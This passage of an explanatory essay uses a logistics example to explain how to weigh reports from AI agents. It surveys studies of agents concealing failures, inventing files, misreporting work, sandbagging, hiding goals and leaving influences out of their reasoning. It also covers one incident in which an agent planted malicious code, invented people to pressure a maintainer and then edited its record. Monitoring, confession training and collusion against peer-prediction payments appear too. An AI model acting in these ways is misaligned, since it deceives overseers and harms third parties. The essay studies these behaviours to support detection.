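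Incentives also affect what language-model agents report. *DecepEval* (2026) compared agents' reports with and without an incentive to mislead, and found more deception with the incentive in all three of its tasks. In one case, an agent under pressure to deliver code was warned that honestly reporting the code as unmodified would bring an immediate penalty. It understood the defect but overstated how much it had finished. So even if A is sure that D's software can count, A can't assume that D will report the count.

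### Reports that carry more

An admission deserves more weight than other reports because it goes against the sender's interest, but it deserves less the more the sender stands to gain from it. A therefore has to know what the sender's interest is. D may admit that its driver left pallets on the dock, which it only has to apologize for, to stop A from asking whether D sold them. C may take the blame for D if the two share an owner and C has better insurance.

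A report is also stronger evidence if A can check it. Suppose D offers the reading from a public weighbridge that its truck crossed just after leaving C's gate. A faulty carrier is less likely to make this offer because the reading could expose it. If 90% of sound carriers but only 20% of faulty ones would make the offer, the offer alone lowers A's suspicion of D from 30% to 9%. A should still get the reading, directly from the weighbridge operator. If A never checks such offers, faulty carriers will learn to make them as often as sound ones do, and the offers will no longer help A tell them apart.

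An agent that already knows the other evidence can fit its story to it. D, for example, knew what A would find on the dock. A can limit this by making C, D and E commit to their answers before any of them hears the others' answers. Each agent adds random characters to the end of its answer, sends A a hash of the result, and reveals the full text only after all the hashes have arrived. Without the random characters, anyone could find a short answer like "60" by hashing every number up to 100.

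The questions should cover details that a liar would have to invent. Asking D for the bay and time of the pickup doesn't help, because D knows both whether or not it stole anything. But if D received 100 units and claims 60, it has to make up how a load of 60 was stacked, and its answer may contradict a photograph that the driver waiting behind D's truck happened to take.

### Why a faulty agent can be sincere

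These methods put pressure on an agent that knows what it did, but E may not know. Kuznets (2024), in *Communication Modalities*, analysed systems in which a fault can corrupt an agent's memory as well as its behaviour, so that the agent remembers a message nobody sent or a count nobody made. In the paper's logic, an agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every situation the agent cannot tell apart from its actual one. But whatever an agent remembers, there is a possible situation in which it has the same memories and none of the remembered events took place. No agent can therefore know that an event happened, even if every agent is working properly.

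As a result, an agent can never know that it is sound but can sometimes know that it is faulty, an asymmetry described in *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* (van Ditmarsch, Fruzsa and colleagues, 2024). E would know it was faulty, for example, if it found two different totals stored for a single scan and no sound inspector could have stored both. An agent's admission of a fault can therefore rest on knowledge, unlike a claim to be sound.

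Kuznets replaces knowledge with a weaker notion of belief. Agent *i* believes a statement φ if it knows that φ is true provided that *i* itself is sound:

*Bᵢ*φ = *Kᵢ*(*correctᵢ* → φ)

If φ is the statement "*i* is sound", the part in brackets becomes "if *i* is sound, then *i* is sound", which every agent knows. So every agent, including a faulty one, believes itself to be sound. If A asks E whether it is working properly, E can sincerely answer yes whether it is sound or broken, so the likelihood ratio of a sincere yes is exactly 1.

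The same logic gives the content of a message from an agent that may be faulty:

*Hᵢ*φ = *correctᵢ* → *Bᵢ*φ

In words, if the sender is sound, it believes φ. A sound agent's beliefs are true, so A can conclude from D's report that either D is faulty or 60 units changed hands. A already used each of the three statements this way to reach its two explanations. To be certain of anything more, A has to combine reports from several agents or find evidence that doesn't depend on them.

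Language-model agents often make honest mistakes about their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 software repairs. They then asked a fresh copy of each model, which had no repair of its own to defend, how likely the finished repair was to be correct.

| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
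|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

An investigator could correct for overconfidence if the models were more confident about the repairs that worked, but they barely were. Given one successful and one failed repair, they would rate the successful one higher only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The problem also occurs outside software. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models controlling agents that act in a physical or simulated environment, and all eight generally overestimated how much of the task they had completed, even after it was over.

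Asking an agent what is wrong with its work, rather than whether the work is right, helps somewhat. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing copies to look for bugs first, the share of failed repairs that received a confident rating fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2 Codex, however, the estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad repairs, so they didn't separate the two any better. The other two models lowered their estimates more for the failed repairs, though with only 100 tasks the difference could be chance. A should still ask E what could be wrong with its count, rather than whether the count is right, because the answer may include something A can check.

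### How often agents misreport their work

Agents also give false reports when they have the information to give true ones. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 simple tasks that they could not complete as instructed, because a tool was broken or a file was missing or useless. Nobody encouraged the agents to lie. When they could not open a file they had to read, they answered without mentioning this in 62.5% of runs on average. When the document they had to download did not exist, they invented it in 45% of runs and saved it under the requested name, without indicating to the user that it was made up. In those runs, the agent could have given an investigator the invented file as proof that it had done the task.

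These rates can go into the formula if we assume that agents that can read the file always answer as if they had read it. We again start with a 30% suspicion that something went wrong. For the average model, an answer that mentions no trouble lowers the suspicion to 21%. For GPT-4.1, which concealed the failure least often (27.5% of the time), the suspicion falls to 11%. For Kimi K2, which concealed it 97.5% of the time, it falls only to 29%, the same as after D's denial in the invented example. How much a clean report is worth therefore depends heavily on the model that wrote it.

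An agent's instructions also affect how often it conceals failures. In tests with three of the models, removing the demand for a fixed answer format cut concealment by 22 to 40 percentage points. Telling the agents not to guess and to report any problem cut it by 33 to 48 points, but 25% to 50% of the runs still contained a concealed failure. A could drop the standard delivery form and ask D to describe any problems in its own words. This takes no extra effort and may help if D has no motive to lie.

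Newer models vary just as much. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing an inbox. It put each agent under some pressure, such as a broken attachment, a limit on searches or a notice from someone in authority. A language model then compared each agent's report with the record of what the agent had seen and done. It classified 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs as deceptive, compared with 1.7% of GPT-6 Astra's and none of Claude Opus 5's 472. In one run, Gemini used up its search quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible email thread.

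These percentages cover all runs with a clear verdict, including those in which nothing went wrong, so they probably understate how often agents misreported their failures. Most of the deceptive reports contained a false claim, which a record can contradict, but others left something out. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a notice threatening its future eligibility, stopped removing songs from a playlist, and then reported only the songs it had added. To notice an omission like this, A would have to compare D's report with everything D had promised to do.

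Scoring can also reward a false report. Two agents in AgentDecept had to forward a return label they could not open. One said so. The other wrote its own label, sent it under the original filename, reported success and received the higher score for completing the task.

Similar behaviour occurs in the models that AI companies use internally. METR, an independent evaluator, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. METR's examples of deception include erasing evidence and discouraging people from looking into a falsehood. The evidence comes partly from incidents in real use, which METR weighted more heavily than staged demonstrations. METR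 also found that the agents were weak at stealth, and judged that they could not have hidden a large unauthorised operation from an active investigation.

An agent may alter the record of what it did when someone challenges it. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published an *Incident Report* on agents that took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations while working on a hacking exercise. The agents took 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

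AISI had switched off some safety filters and given the agents open internet access, and some of the prompts wrongly implied that the exercise had no legitimate solution. AISI cannot yet say how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who argues that people told a system to hack and it hacked. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research replies that similar behaviour has appeared at several developers despite their strong financial reasons to prevent it. For A, this disagreement is about how common such agents are, since on either view the owner of a carrier could build one.

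### What an agent's stated reasoning adds

A might ask E how it arrived at 100, hoping the explanation will reveal a copied figure. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers have tested whether this text mentions what determined the answer. The usual test adds a hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key, that points to a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. If the model switches to that option, the hint influenced it, and an honest explanation should mention the hint.

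Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test 41,832 times on 12 models with publicly available weights. When a hint changed the answer, the models' written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. An earlier Anthropic study, which Young cites, found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

A would see even less, because it normally receives only the final answer. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), the two texts are compared in 10,506 cases where a model followed a misleading hint:

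| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

About two-thirds of the answers therefore gave no sign of what had influenced them. When models followed a professor, they mentioned it in both the reasoning and the answer in 58.8% of cases, but when the hint was information they should not have had, they mentioned it only in the reasoning in 62.7% of cases. Young searched for keywords such as "professor" and "leaked", so the counts miss paraphrases and include mentions that fall short of admitting influence. They still suggest that E's explanation is most likely to leave out the kind of shortcut A is looking for. A should take it seriously if E says it used the packing list, but learns little if E doesn't mention the list.

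Access to the reasoning would help, provided someone other than E's owner had recorded it. METR found that the most advanced models still needed to reason in ordinary language on hard tasks, and concluded that monitoring this reasoning would probably work. But a reader can't always tell which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured the importance of each step by restarting a model 50 times from that point and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark had no effect, but the second raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

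Language models that read the solutions picked out the steps that mattered better than a simple baseline did, but fell far short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. After special training, they came close to that limit on solutions with wrong answers, the kind an investigator would read. The experiments used small models solving mathematics problems, so the results may not carry over to a carrier's software. A also could not repeat the measurement on D, because it would have to restart D's model partway through its reasoning.

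### Training models to confess

Developers can try to change the likelihood ratio by training a model to admit what it did. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that gives its normal answer and then, on request, a separate confession. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts. During training, a second model scores the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the answer's score, so a model that cheated on a test can keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

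*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the model doesn't simply learn to fool the second scorer too. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that an honest attempt passes 10% of the time, while a trick fools the first scorer 50% of the time. The model then gets more reward on average by using the trick. A lie in the confession might also succeed 50% of the time, but an honest admission is easy to write and easy to check, because the model can point to the trick. If the second scorer accepts honest admissions more than half of the time, the model gets more reward on average by admitting the trick than by lying about it.

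An experiment with a deliberately weak scorer supports this. The model had to alternate between sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words, and it learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. This fooled the scorer, which counted badly, more and more often. The same scorer graded the confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

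The argument is weaker for false denials. A scorer can easily check an admission that points to a specific trick, but to check a denial, it has to re-examine the whole answer. If a model can predict which violations the scorer will miss, training may reward it for leaving them out. OpenAI reports that almost all the missed confessions so far came from real confusion about the instructions, and describes the work as a proof of concept.

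In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, so the value of a confession that reports no violation also depends on how often the model broke instructions. If it broke them in half of the cases, it hid about 9% of its violations, and such a report would lower a 30% suspicion to about 4%. If it broke them in a tenth of the cases, it hid 44% of its violations, and the report would lower the same 30% suspicion to only 16%. The 4% and 16% figures assume that a model that followed its instructions never confesses to breaking them.

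A model may also confess to an act without giving its motive. Barak and colleagues tested whether a model would fail on purpose to avoid triggering a rule against its release, and found that it often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why. They add that a model might confess honestly when asked but not volunteer what nobody thought to ask about.

Training a model to admit factual errors can also make it reveal a secret goal. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes training models on 770 examples of such admissions, then questioning them about hidden objectives set by their instructions. The trained models revealed the objectives almost every time, even when they had been told to keep them secret and given a false objective to offer instead. Without the training, questioning detected almost nothing.

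### Agents that someone else trained

A cannot train D to confess. D's owner could, but would gain little from an agent that tells customers about lost goods. So the *Spilling the Beans* result for models not trained to confess applies to D. If D's owner has told it to divert units and keep quiet, A should expect to learn almost nothing from questioning alone.

The findings on false reports apply more directly to D, because those researchers also judged agents by comparing their reports with what had happened. The findings show that a false report of success is a realistic possibility even when nobody has told the agent to lie. They don't give A a rate for D, because the rate in *AgentDecept* ranged from zero to almost a quarter, and D's owner can change the model or its instructions without telling anyone. In most of the models, notices from someone in authority accounted for the most deceptive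 reports, and D receives orders from an owner whose messages A never sees. A can estimate D's rates by comparing D's reports on past orders with A's counts, but admissions are so rare that this may take hundreds of orders.

A can copy one feature of confession training by writing a contract that penalizes admitting a fault less than hiding it. The table shows the effect using invented rates, again starting from a 30% suspicion of D.

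| Contract terms | Faulty carriers that admit | Sound carriers that admit | Suspicion after an admission | Suspicion after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leniency | 5% | 1% | 68% | 29% |
| Some leniency | 50% | 5% | 81% | 18% |
| Too much leniency | 50% | 25% | 46% | 22% |

Some leniency makes both answers more informative, because a denial is better evidence that a carrier is sound when half of the faulty carriers no longer deny fault. With too much leniency, sound carriers start to confess because it costs less than arguing, and an admission becomes weaker evidence of fault than it was with no leniency. A can reduce this risk by charging carriers that admit a loss the full price of the missing units, and adding a penalty for those that deny a loss and are later proved wrong. A sound carrier then loses money by confessing, while a faulty one has a reason to admit the loss before A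 finds the weighbridge record.

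## Combining reports from several agents

A milder contract may get D to talk, but A can also ask everyone who was at the gate the same question. Their agreement is stronger evidence than one report only if they didn't all get the answer from the same source.

### What independence is worth

Suppose three witnesses tell A whether D's truck left C's gate full, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If two of them copy the third, all three are right or wrong together, so the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single witness.

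A single copier cancels the benefit of a majority vote. If E repeats whatever C says, C and E always form a majority. Copying matters even more when the answers are unanimous. If three independent witnesses are each right 80% of the time, they are all right in 51.2% of cases and all wrong in 0.8%, so when they agree they are right 98.5% of the time. If they agree because of copying, they are right only 80% of the time.

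One lying agent lowers the majority's accuracy more than two copying agents do. If one of the three always gives the wrong answer, the majority is right only when both of the others are, which happens 64% of the time.

A can check for copying in past orders where it later learned the true quantity. Two independent witnesses who are each wrong in 20% of orders should both be wrong in about 4%. If C and E were both wrong in 15%, they probably share a source, although bad light at the gate can also mislead two honest counters on the same day.

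### Making the agents their own investigators

*POIROT* applies this idea to language-model agents by having the agents that did a task work out what made it fail. The procedure has five phases:

1. A language model reads a description of the system and lists everything that could have caused the failure, including hardware, software and people as well as agents. If the list has *N* entries, a verdict is a row of *N* zeros and ones.
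2. Each agent reviews its own part of the log alone and reports anything that looks wrong, in its own work or in another agent's.
3. The agents read one another's reports and question one another.
4. Each agent votes in private by writing a 1 against every entry it blames. It may blame several or none.
5. A program adds up the votes, giving some more weight than others.

The weight of agent *i*'s vote is:

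*wᵢ* = β + ½(1 − *dᵢ*/*N*)

Here β is 0.25, and *dᵢ* is the number of positions in which agent *i*'s vote differs from a vote that blames only agent *i*. An agent that blames only itself has *dᵢ* = 0 and gets the highest weight, 0.75. An agent that blames only one other suspect differs in two positions, so with A's five companies as the suspects, its weight would be 0.25 + ½(1 − 2/5) = 0.55. Each suspect's score is the sum of the weights of the votes against it, and the method blames the suspect with the highest score.

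The weights are meant to favour the agents closest to the fault, but replacing them with equal weights changed no verdict in any test. Each extra name in a vote lowers its weight by only 1/(2*N), so the weights could matter only if two suspects had almost the same number of votes. Suppose that, in A's order, C and E blame D, and D blames C. D scores 1.10 and C scores 0.55, and a plain count of votes gives the same result. Both methods would also give this result if C and E were colluding.

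### Separate votes and discussion

The tests used 121 failed runs from Who&When and two systems with deliberately inserted faults. In the first system, three agents plan walking therapy with a robotic exoskeleton for children with cerebral palsy. The faults included a doctor understating a child's pain, a sensor giving a false reading and a parent pressing for more sessions than the rules allow. Runs had one, two or all five faults. In the second system, twelve agents, one of them faulty, research a share, debate the risks and decide whether to buy it.

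For comparison, a single language model read the whole log and named the culprit. The table shows how often each approach got the answer exactly right, with three different models used as the agents and the judge.

| System and model | Single judge | Separate votes | Votes after sharing reports | Votes after sharing and questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30.6% | 55.4% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
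| Who&When, GPT-OSS 120B | 40.5% | 47.9% | 49.6% | 53.7% |
| Who&When, GPT-OSS 20B | 36.4% | 49.6% | 46.3% | 50.4% |
| Therapy, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.3% | 63.3% | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| Therapy, GPT-OSS 120B | 32.0% | 46.7% | 44.7% | 29.3% |
| Therapy, GPT-OSS 20B | 12.7% | 30.7% | 32.0% | 18.7% |
| Trading, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.9% | 85.3% | 36.3% | 66.7% |
| Trading, GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3% | 83.3% | 34.3% | 48.0% |
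| Trading, GPT-OSS 20B | 40.2% | 66.7% | 53.9% | 50.0% |

Each agent voted after writing its own report and before seeing anyone else's. These separate votes beat the single judge in all nine rows, and chance could explain the difference in only one, GPT-OSS 120B on Who&When.

On the trading system with DeepSeek, only 35% of individual votes were exactly right, but the combined verdict was right in 85.3% of runs. The wrong votes were spread across different suspects, so the culprit could come first even when most votes were wrong. Voting works only as long as the errors are spread out in this way.

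Writing a report before voting helped on the therapy and trading systems. On Who&When, with all three models, it changed slightly more verdicts from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

The task was much harder when there was more than one fault. In the therapy system with DeepSeek, separate votes gave the exact answer in 43 of 50 runs with one fault and 52 of 100 with several. When all five faults were present, the agents found the complete set in 4 of 10 runs with DeepSeek and in none with the other two models.

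Separate voting processed 5 to 23 times as much text as the single judge, because every agent had to read its part of the log twice. On the trading system, the full procedure processed about 80 to 110 times as much, mostly for questioning. With two of the models, questioning recovered some of what sharing had lost on that system, but no configuration of the trading or therapy system did better with questioning than with separate votes.

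### How sharing reports produced a false consensus

Letting agents read one another's reports cut accuracy on the trading system by 49 percentage points with DeepSeek and GPT-OSS 120B, and by 13 points with GPT-OSS 20B. In the other two systems, it raised or lowered accuracy by at most about 5 points.

An agent that voted alone usually named the suspect it considered most serious. After reading the others' reports, it kept that suspect and added the one most of its peers had mentioned. Suppose seven of the twelve agents blame the risk manager, who is guilty, and five blame the analyst who reads company accounts. If all seven add the analyst as a precaution, the risk manager still has seven votes, but the analyst has twelve.

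With DeepSeek, the group blamed this analyst in 16 or 17 of the 17 runs for each of four faults unrelated to the analyst. The trading data contained some oddities that the researchers had not inserted, and the agents converged on a component that looked strange instead of the one that caused the failure. The shared summary also included a list of suspects that several agents had flagged, which may have encouraged them to converge. Nobody has tested the procedure without that list.

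Economists call a similar effect an informational cascade, in which people ignore what they know and copy those who acted before them. The trading agents instead kept what they knew and added the popular suspect, so each vote still looked partly right. *POIROT* suggests dividing each vote among the names it contains, but that can't put the culprit ahead if everyone adds the same suspect. Every vote that gives the risk manager half a point would also give the analyst half a point.

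This gives A another reason to use the sealed answers described earlier, and B shouldn't circulate a summary before A has them all.

### Faulty agents as voters

The procedure almost always missed one fault. The trading system has an agent whose job is to make the strongest case for buying a share. In the faulty version, this agent called its report a case for buying but led with the risks and undermined the good news. The full procedure identified the agent in 3 of 51 runs, separate votes in 6 and the single judge in 2. The agent's report contained no obvious falsehood, and caution looks reasonable in a discussion of risk. The other agents had to compare the report with the agent's assigned job to notice the fault. A carrier that works against its customer by choosing slow routes and crowded depots could escape notice in the same way.

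*POIROT* doesn't show whether the faulty agents lied when they voted. The inserted faults affected the agents' work, and some were serious fabrications, such as a company scandal that a news analyst invented. But the voting instructions told every agent to set aside its usual role and help find the cause, and no test gave an agent a reason to protect itself. The paper reports votes by role but doesn't separate those of faulty agents, so we can't tell how often a culprit accused itself, blamed another agent or abstained.

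The difference may not matter much in a group of twelve, where one false vote can rarely outweigh the others, but it matters a great deal with only three agents, C, D and E. In these tests, one operator also controlled all the agents and gave them accurate logs. A can't compel C or D to run such a review, and each would bring a log that its own software wrote.

### Auditors that pass on an accusation

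Instead of holding a vote, A could give all the reports to an independent auditor. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, tested this on a simulated supply chain of six companies, from raw materials to a shop. Each company's agent completed its step and filed a report. An agent that saw a problem described the evidence in its report and could also name the step where it suspected the problem had started. Arslan inserted a defect, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing document, at one of the first five steps. The auditor, a different language model, then read the reports and named one step as the origin.

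The auditor usually followed the agents' suspicions, even when they were wrong. In 59.5% of the runs where agents running on GPT-4.1 mini raised suspicions, none of them named the true origin. The auditor found it in 4.1% of those runs, although a random guess among the five steps would have been right 20% of the time. The same auditor found the origin in 60.3% of those runs when it was given the original documents instead of the reports.

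To test this explanation, Arslan deleted the phrase "Suspected origin: step N" from the reports and left the evidence unchanged. The next table shows how often the auditor then found the true origin in runs where the agents had suspected only wrong steps.

| Auditor or setting | GPT-4.1 mini agents, with suspicion | GPT-4.1 mini agents, without | Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, with suspicion | Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, without |
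|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original auditor (Qwen3-30B) | 4.1% | 45.2% | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.0% | 28.1% | 16.0% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.5% | 52.5% | 46.0% | 76.5% |
| Software supply chain | 6.8% | 54.5% | 11.5% | 72.6% |

The first row comes from an exploratory analysis. Arslan fixed the methods for the other three before collecting their data, and all three show the same effect, so it is unlikely to be specific to one auditor or task. Stronger auditors showed it too, and GPT-5 did worse than the original auditor once the suspicions were removed.

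Deleting the suspicions can also reduce accuracy, because some of them are right. When an agent had named the true origin, removing the phrase reduced the original auditor's accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7% with GPT-4.1 mini agents and from 80.6% to 71.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. Based on these figures, deletion improves overall accuracy when the suspicions miss the true origin in more than about a quarter of runs. The Claude agents' suspicions missed it in 27% of runs, and deletion barely changed the auditor's overall accuracy. In the software supply chain, deletion did not measurably reduce accuracy, probably because the remaining evidence was good enough to find the origin.

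Agents' false alarms also misled the auditor. Arslan gave it nearly 8,000 runs in which nothing was wrong and no agent had complained, and it accused nobody. But when an agent had raised a false alarm about a sound run, the auditor blamed an innocent company in 34.4% of runs with GPT-4.1 mini agents and 62.6% with Claude agents, though the second figure comes from only 281 runs.

Arslan's agents were mistaken, not lying. But the auditor could not have checked a lie any better than an honest mistake, so a dishonest agent may only need to accuse someone early and clearly. If B forwards C's complaint that "D lost 40 units", A's auditor should first see only the observations behind it: who counted, with what instrument, at what time and from which documents. The auditor can read C's opinion after writing down its own.

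### Weighting witnesses by their track record

If A knows how reliable each witness has been, it can weight their reports accordingly. An earlier version of *POIROT* tried this by adjusting β based on how often each agent's past votes had been right, but this made a negligible difference. When weights vary only between 0.25 and 0.75, a witness who is usually wrong still influences the result.

TRAVOS, a trust model for open agent systems that Teacy, Patel, Jennings and Luck published in 2006, can reduce a witness's weight almost to nothing. It starts with A's own experience. If D has completed *m* deliveries and failed in *n*, A's estimate that D will complete the next one is:

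(*m* + 1) / (*m* + *n* + 2)

The added 1 and 2 represent initial ignorance, so a carrier with no record gets 50%. In the ten orders used earlier, D carried five and delivered one in full, which gives 2/7, or 29%. Five deliveries is a small sample, so A asks F, another of D's customers, and F reports 18 complete deliveries out of 20. If A accepted this report at face value, its estimate would rise to 20/27, or 74%.

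TRAVOS first asks what happened when F gave similar ratings before. It divides the scale from 0 to 100% into, say, five equal parts. F's report corresponds to 86%, so A looks up earlier cases in which F rated a carrier between 80% and 100% and A then used that carrier. From those deliveries, A calculates ρ, the probability that carriers with such a rating from F really do succeed between 80% and 100% of the time. A then moves F's report towards complete ignorance. If ρ is 1, the report counts in full, and if ρ is 0, it doesn't count at all. For the estimate *E* that F's report implies, the adjusted figure is:

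½ + ρ(*E* − ½)

A adjusts the report's uncertainty in the same way, converts the result back into a number of deliveries, and adds that number to its own.

| A's deliveries after similar ratings from F | ρ | F's 20 deliveries count as | Estimate for D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 complete | 0.94 | about 16 | 70% |
| None yet | 0.20 | about 1 | 34% |
| 5 of 10 complete | 0.01 | less than 0.1 | 29% |

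An agent combining reports gives a little weight to a stranger's report, but almost none to a report from a witness whose praise has often proved wrong. The agent doesn't need to know whether that witness was lying or easily impressed.

TRAVOS needs a history with each witness, and a witness can easily build a good one. F could rate small carriers honestly for a year and then lie once about D, when a large order is at stake. TRAVOS also assumes that D behaves much the same for everyone. If D is careless with A's goods but careful with F's because F has its own scales, an honest report from F can still mislead A.

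Like the Ochiai score, D's 29% shows only an association. Some of the orders D carried may have failed because C packed too little.

### Paying for truthful reports

Track records help only when A eventually learns the truth. If nobody ever learns what happened at the gate, A can compare a report only with other reports. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed peer prediction, which pays each witness according to how well its report predicts another witness's report.

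Suppose A hires two inspectors, E and F, who count each load separately. From experience, 80% of loads are full, and each inspector judges a load correctly 90% of the time. If E sees a full load, F will report it as full with a probability of 88%. If E sees a short load, that probability falls to 35%. A therefore treats E's report of "full" as a forecast of 88% and "short" as a forecast of 35%, then pays:

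$100 × (1 − (*forecast* − *outcome*)²)

The outcome is 1 if F reports a full load and 0 if F reports a short one. Provided that F tells the truth, E can expect these fees:

| What E saw | Fee for reporting "full" | Fee for reporting "short" |
|---|---|---|
| Full load | $89 | $61 |
| Short load | $49 | $77 |

E earns more by telling the truth in both cases. This holds even when E sees a short load, although full loads are more common, because seeing a short load makes it more likely that F saw one too. A simple bonus for agreeing with the majority wouldn't always have this effect. If short loads were rare enough, an inspector who saw one would still expect the other to report a full load, and would earn more by reporting a full load too.

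The scheme has a serious weakness, because the inspectors in this example can earn more by doing no work and giving A no information than by telling the truth. Truth-telling is an equilibrium, meaning that neither inspector gains by changing its behaviour if the other doesn't, but it isn't the only one. If both inspectors report "full" every time without looking, each earns $99, and one that switched to "short" would earn only $57. Always reporting "short" is another equilibrium and pays each inspector $88. Telling the truth pays $86 on average.

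People find such equilibria. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams had online participants play repeatedly for peer-prediction payments. The participants learned to coordinate on uninformative answers, whereas most of those whose pay did not depend on their peers' reports told the truth. Without incentives, E is less likely to be honest than a participant with nothing to hide, but the result shows that peer-prediction payments can make reports worse.

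In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) proposed a remedy that uses many tasks. A pays inspectors for agreeing about the same load and deducts the rate at which their reports on different loads agree. Truthful inspectors agree 82% of the time on the same load and about 62% of the time on different loads, so they score 0.20. Inspectors who always say "full" agree every time in both cases, so they score 1 − 1 = 0.

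But inspectors can still coordinate on something other than the load. If they report "short" whenever the order number is odd, their reports always match for the same load and match half the time for different loads. That scores 0.5, more than twice what they would score by reporting truthfully. Copying C's packing lists could also score well, because the lists differ from load to load.

Payments must also exceed what a witness can gain elsewhere. If E sees a short load, it earns $28 more by reporting it than by certifying the load as full, so C can buy a false certificate for anything above $28. A could multiply every fee by ten, but this would also increase the reward for coordination. Peer prediction is therefore better suited to keeping a disinterested inspector attentive than to getting the truth from C or D, which stand to gain or lose the value of forty units.

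A can make all these schemes harder to exploit by occasionally counting a load itself and paying according to that count. Even rare checks give the inspectors a reason to look at the pallets. The checks must be unpredictable, and A must be able to carry them out before the goods leave the gate.

### One owner with many names

So far, we have assumed that each name belongs to a different party. In an open system, though, one owner may be able to register as many agents as it likes. Douceur (2002) called this a Sybil attack and argued in *The Sybil Attack* that a system can't rule it out without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources. Language-model agents make the attack easier, because each identity can have its own writing style and keep up its own correspondence.

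If C registers a packing agent, a gate agent and a billing agent, C has three votes against D's one. Private voting doesn't help, because agents with the same owner can agree on their answers beforehand.

TRAVOS resists this attack a little better. If twenty new identities all report that D completed 18 of 20 deliveries, A counts each report as about one delivery. Together they raise A's estimate for D from 29% to 60%, and even a thousand would raise it only to about 71%. But D's owner can first have these identities rate other carriers honestly, so that A comes to trust them. Peer prediction does worse, because A may pay two of the owner's agents for agreeing with each other.

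*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* relies on repeated disputes to eventually single out the malicious agent. Multiple identities also undermine this. Suppose D's owner sets up three more carriers, and each starts a dispute with C. C is now in four disputes, while each carrier is in one. Each dispute still correctly shows that one of two parties is at fault, but counting disputes singles out C, which did nothing wrong.

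A therefore has to count owners instead of names. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes causal attribution (which agent caused an outcome) from principal attribution (who authorised the agent's action). A valid signature doesn't show whether the same company holds nineteen other keys. A can require each witness to provide a company registration, bank account or insurance policy, which are harder to get in large numbers than keys. Even so, two registered companies can have the same parent, and a witness with a separate owner can accept a bribe.

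A can also choose the witnesses itself, since references that D supplies may all come from D's owner. If A picks at random from companies it has already paid or delivered to, false identities are harder to plant, because each one would have had to do real business with A beforehand.

### Agents that return under new names

An owner can also use identities one after another. D's record of one complete delivery in five gives it an estimate of 29%. If D closes its account and returns as "D Express", it has no record, and A's formula gives it 50%. Any carrier with an estimate below 50% can improve it by starting again. A also loses the evidence against D from past disputes, unless it can link the two names.

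A could discourage this by giving newcomers a lower starting estimate. With the formula (*m* + 1) / (*m* + *n* + 5), a newcomer starts at 20%, and D's record also gives 20%, so D gains nothing from a new name. But honest newcomers then take longer to earn trust. A carrier that makes no mistakes reaches 80% after three deliveries under the original formula but needs fifteen under the stricter one, and it may not find enough customers willing to try it.

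In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) concluded that distrust of newcomers is a largely unavoidable drawback of letting people take new names freely. They suggested giving each person one identifier that can't be replaced within a given community. For companies, that requires a registrar who knows who owns each company and refuses to give the same owner a second identifier.

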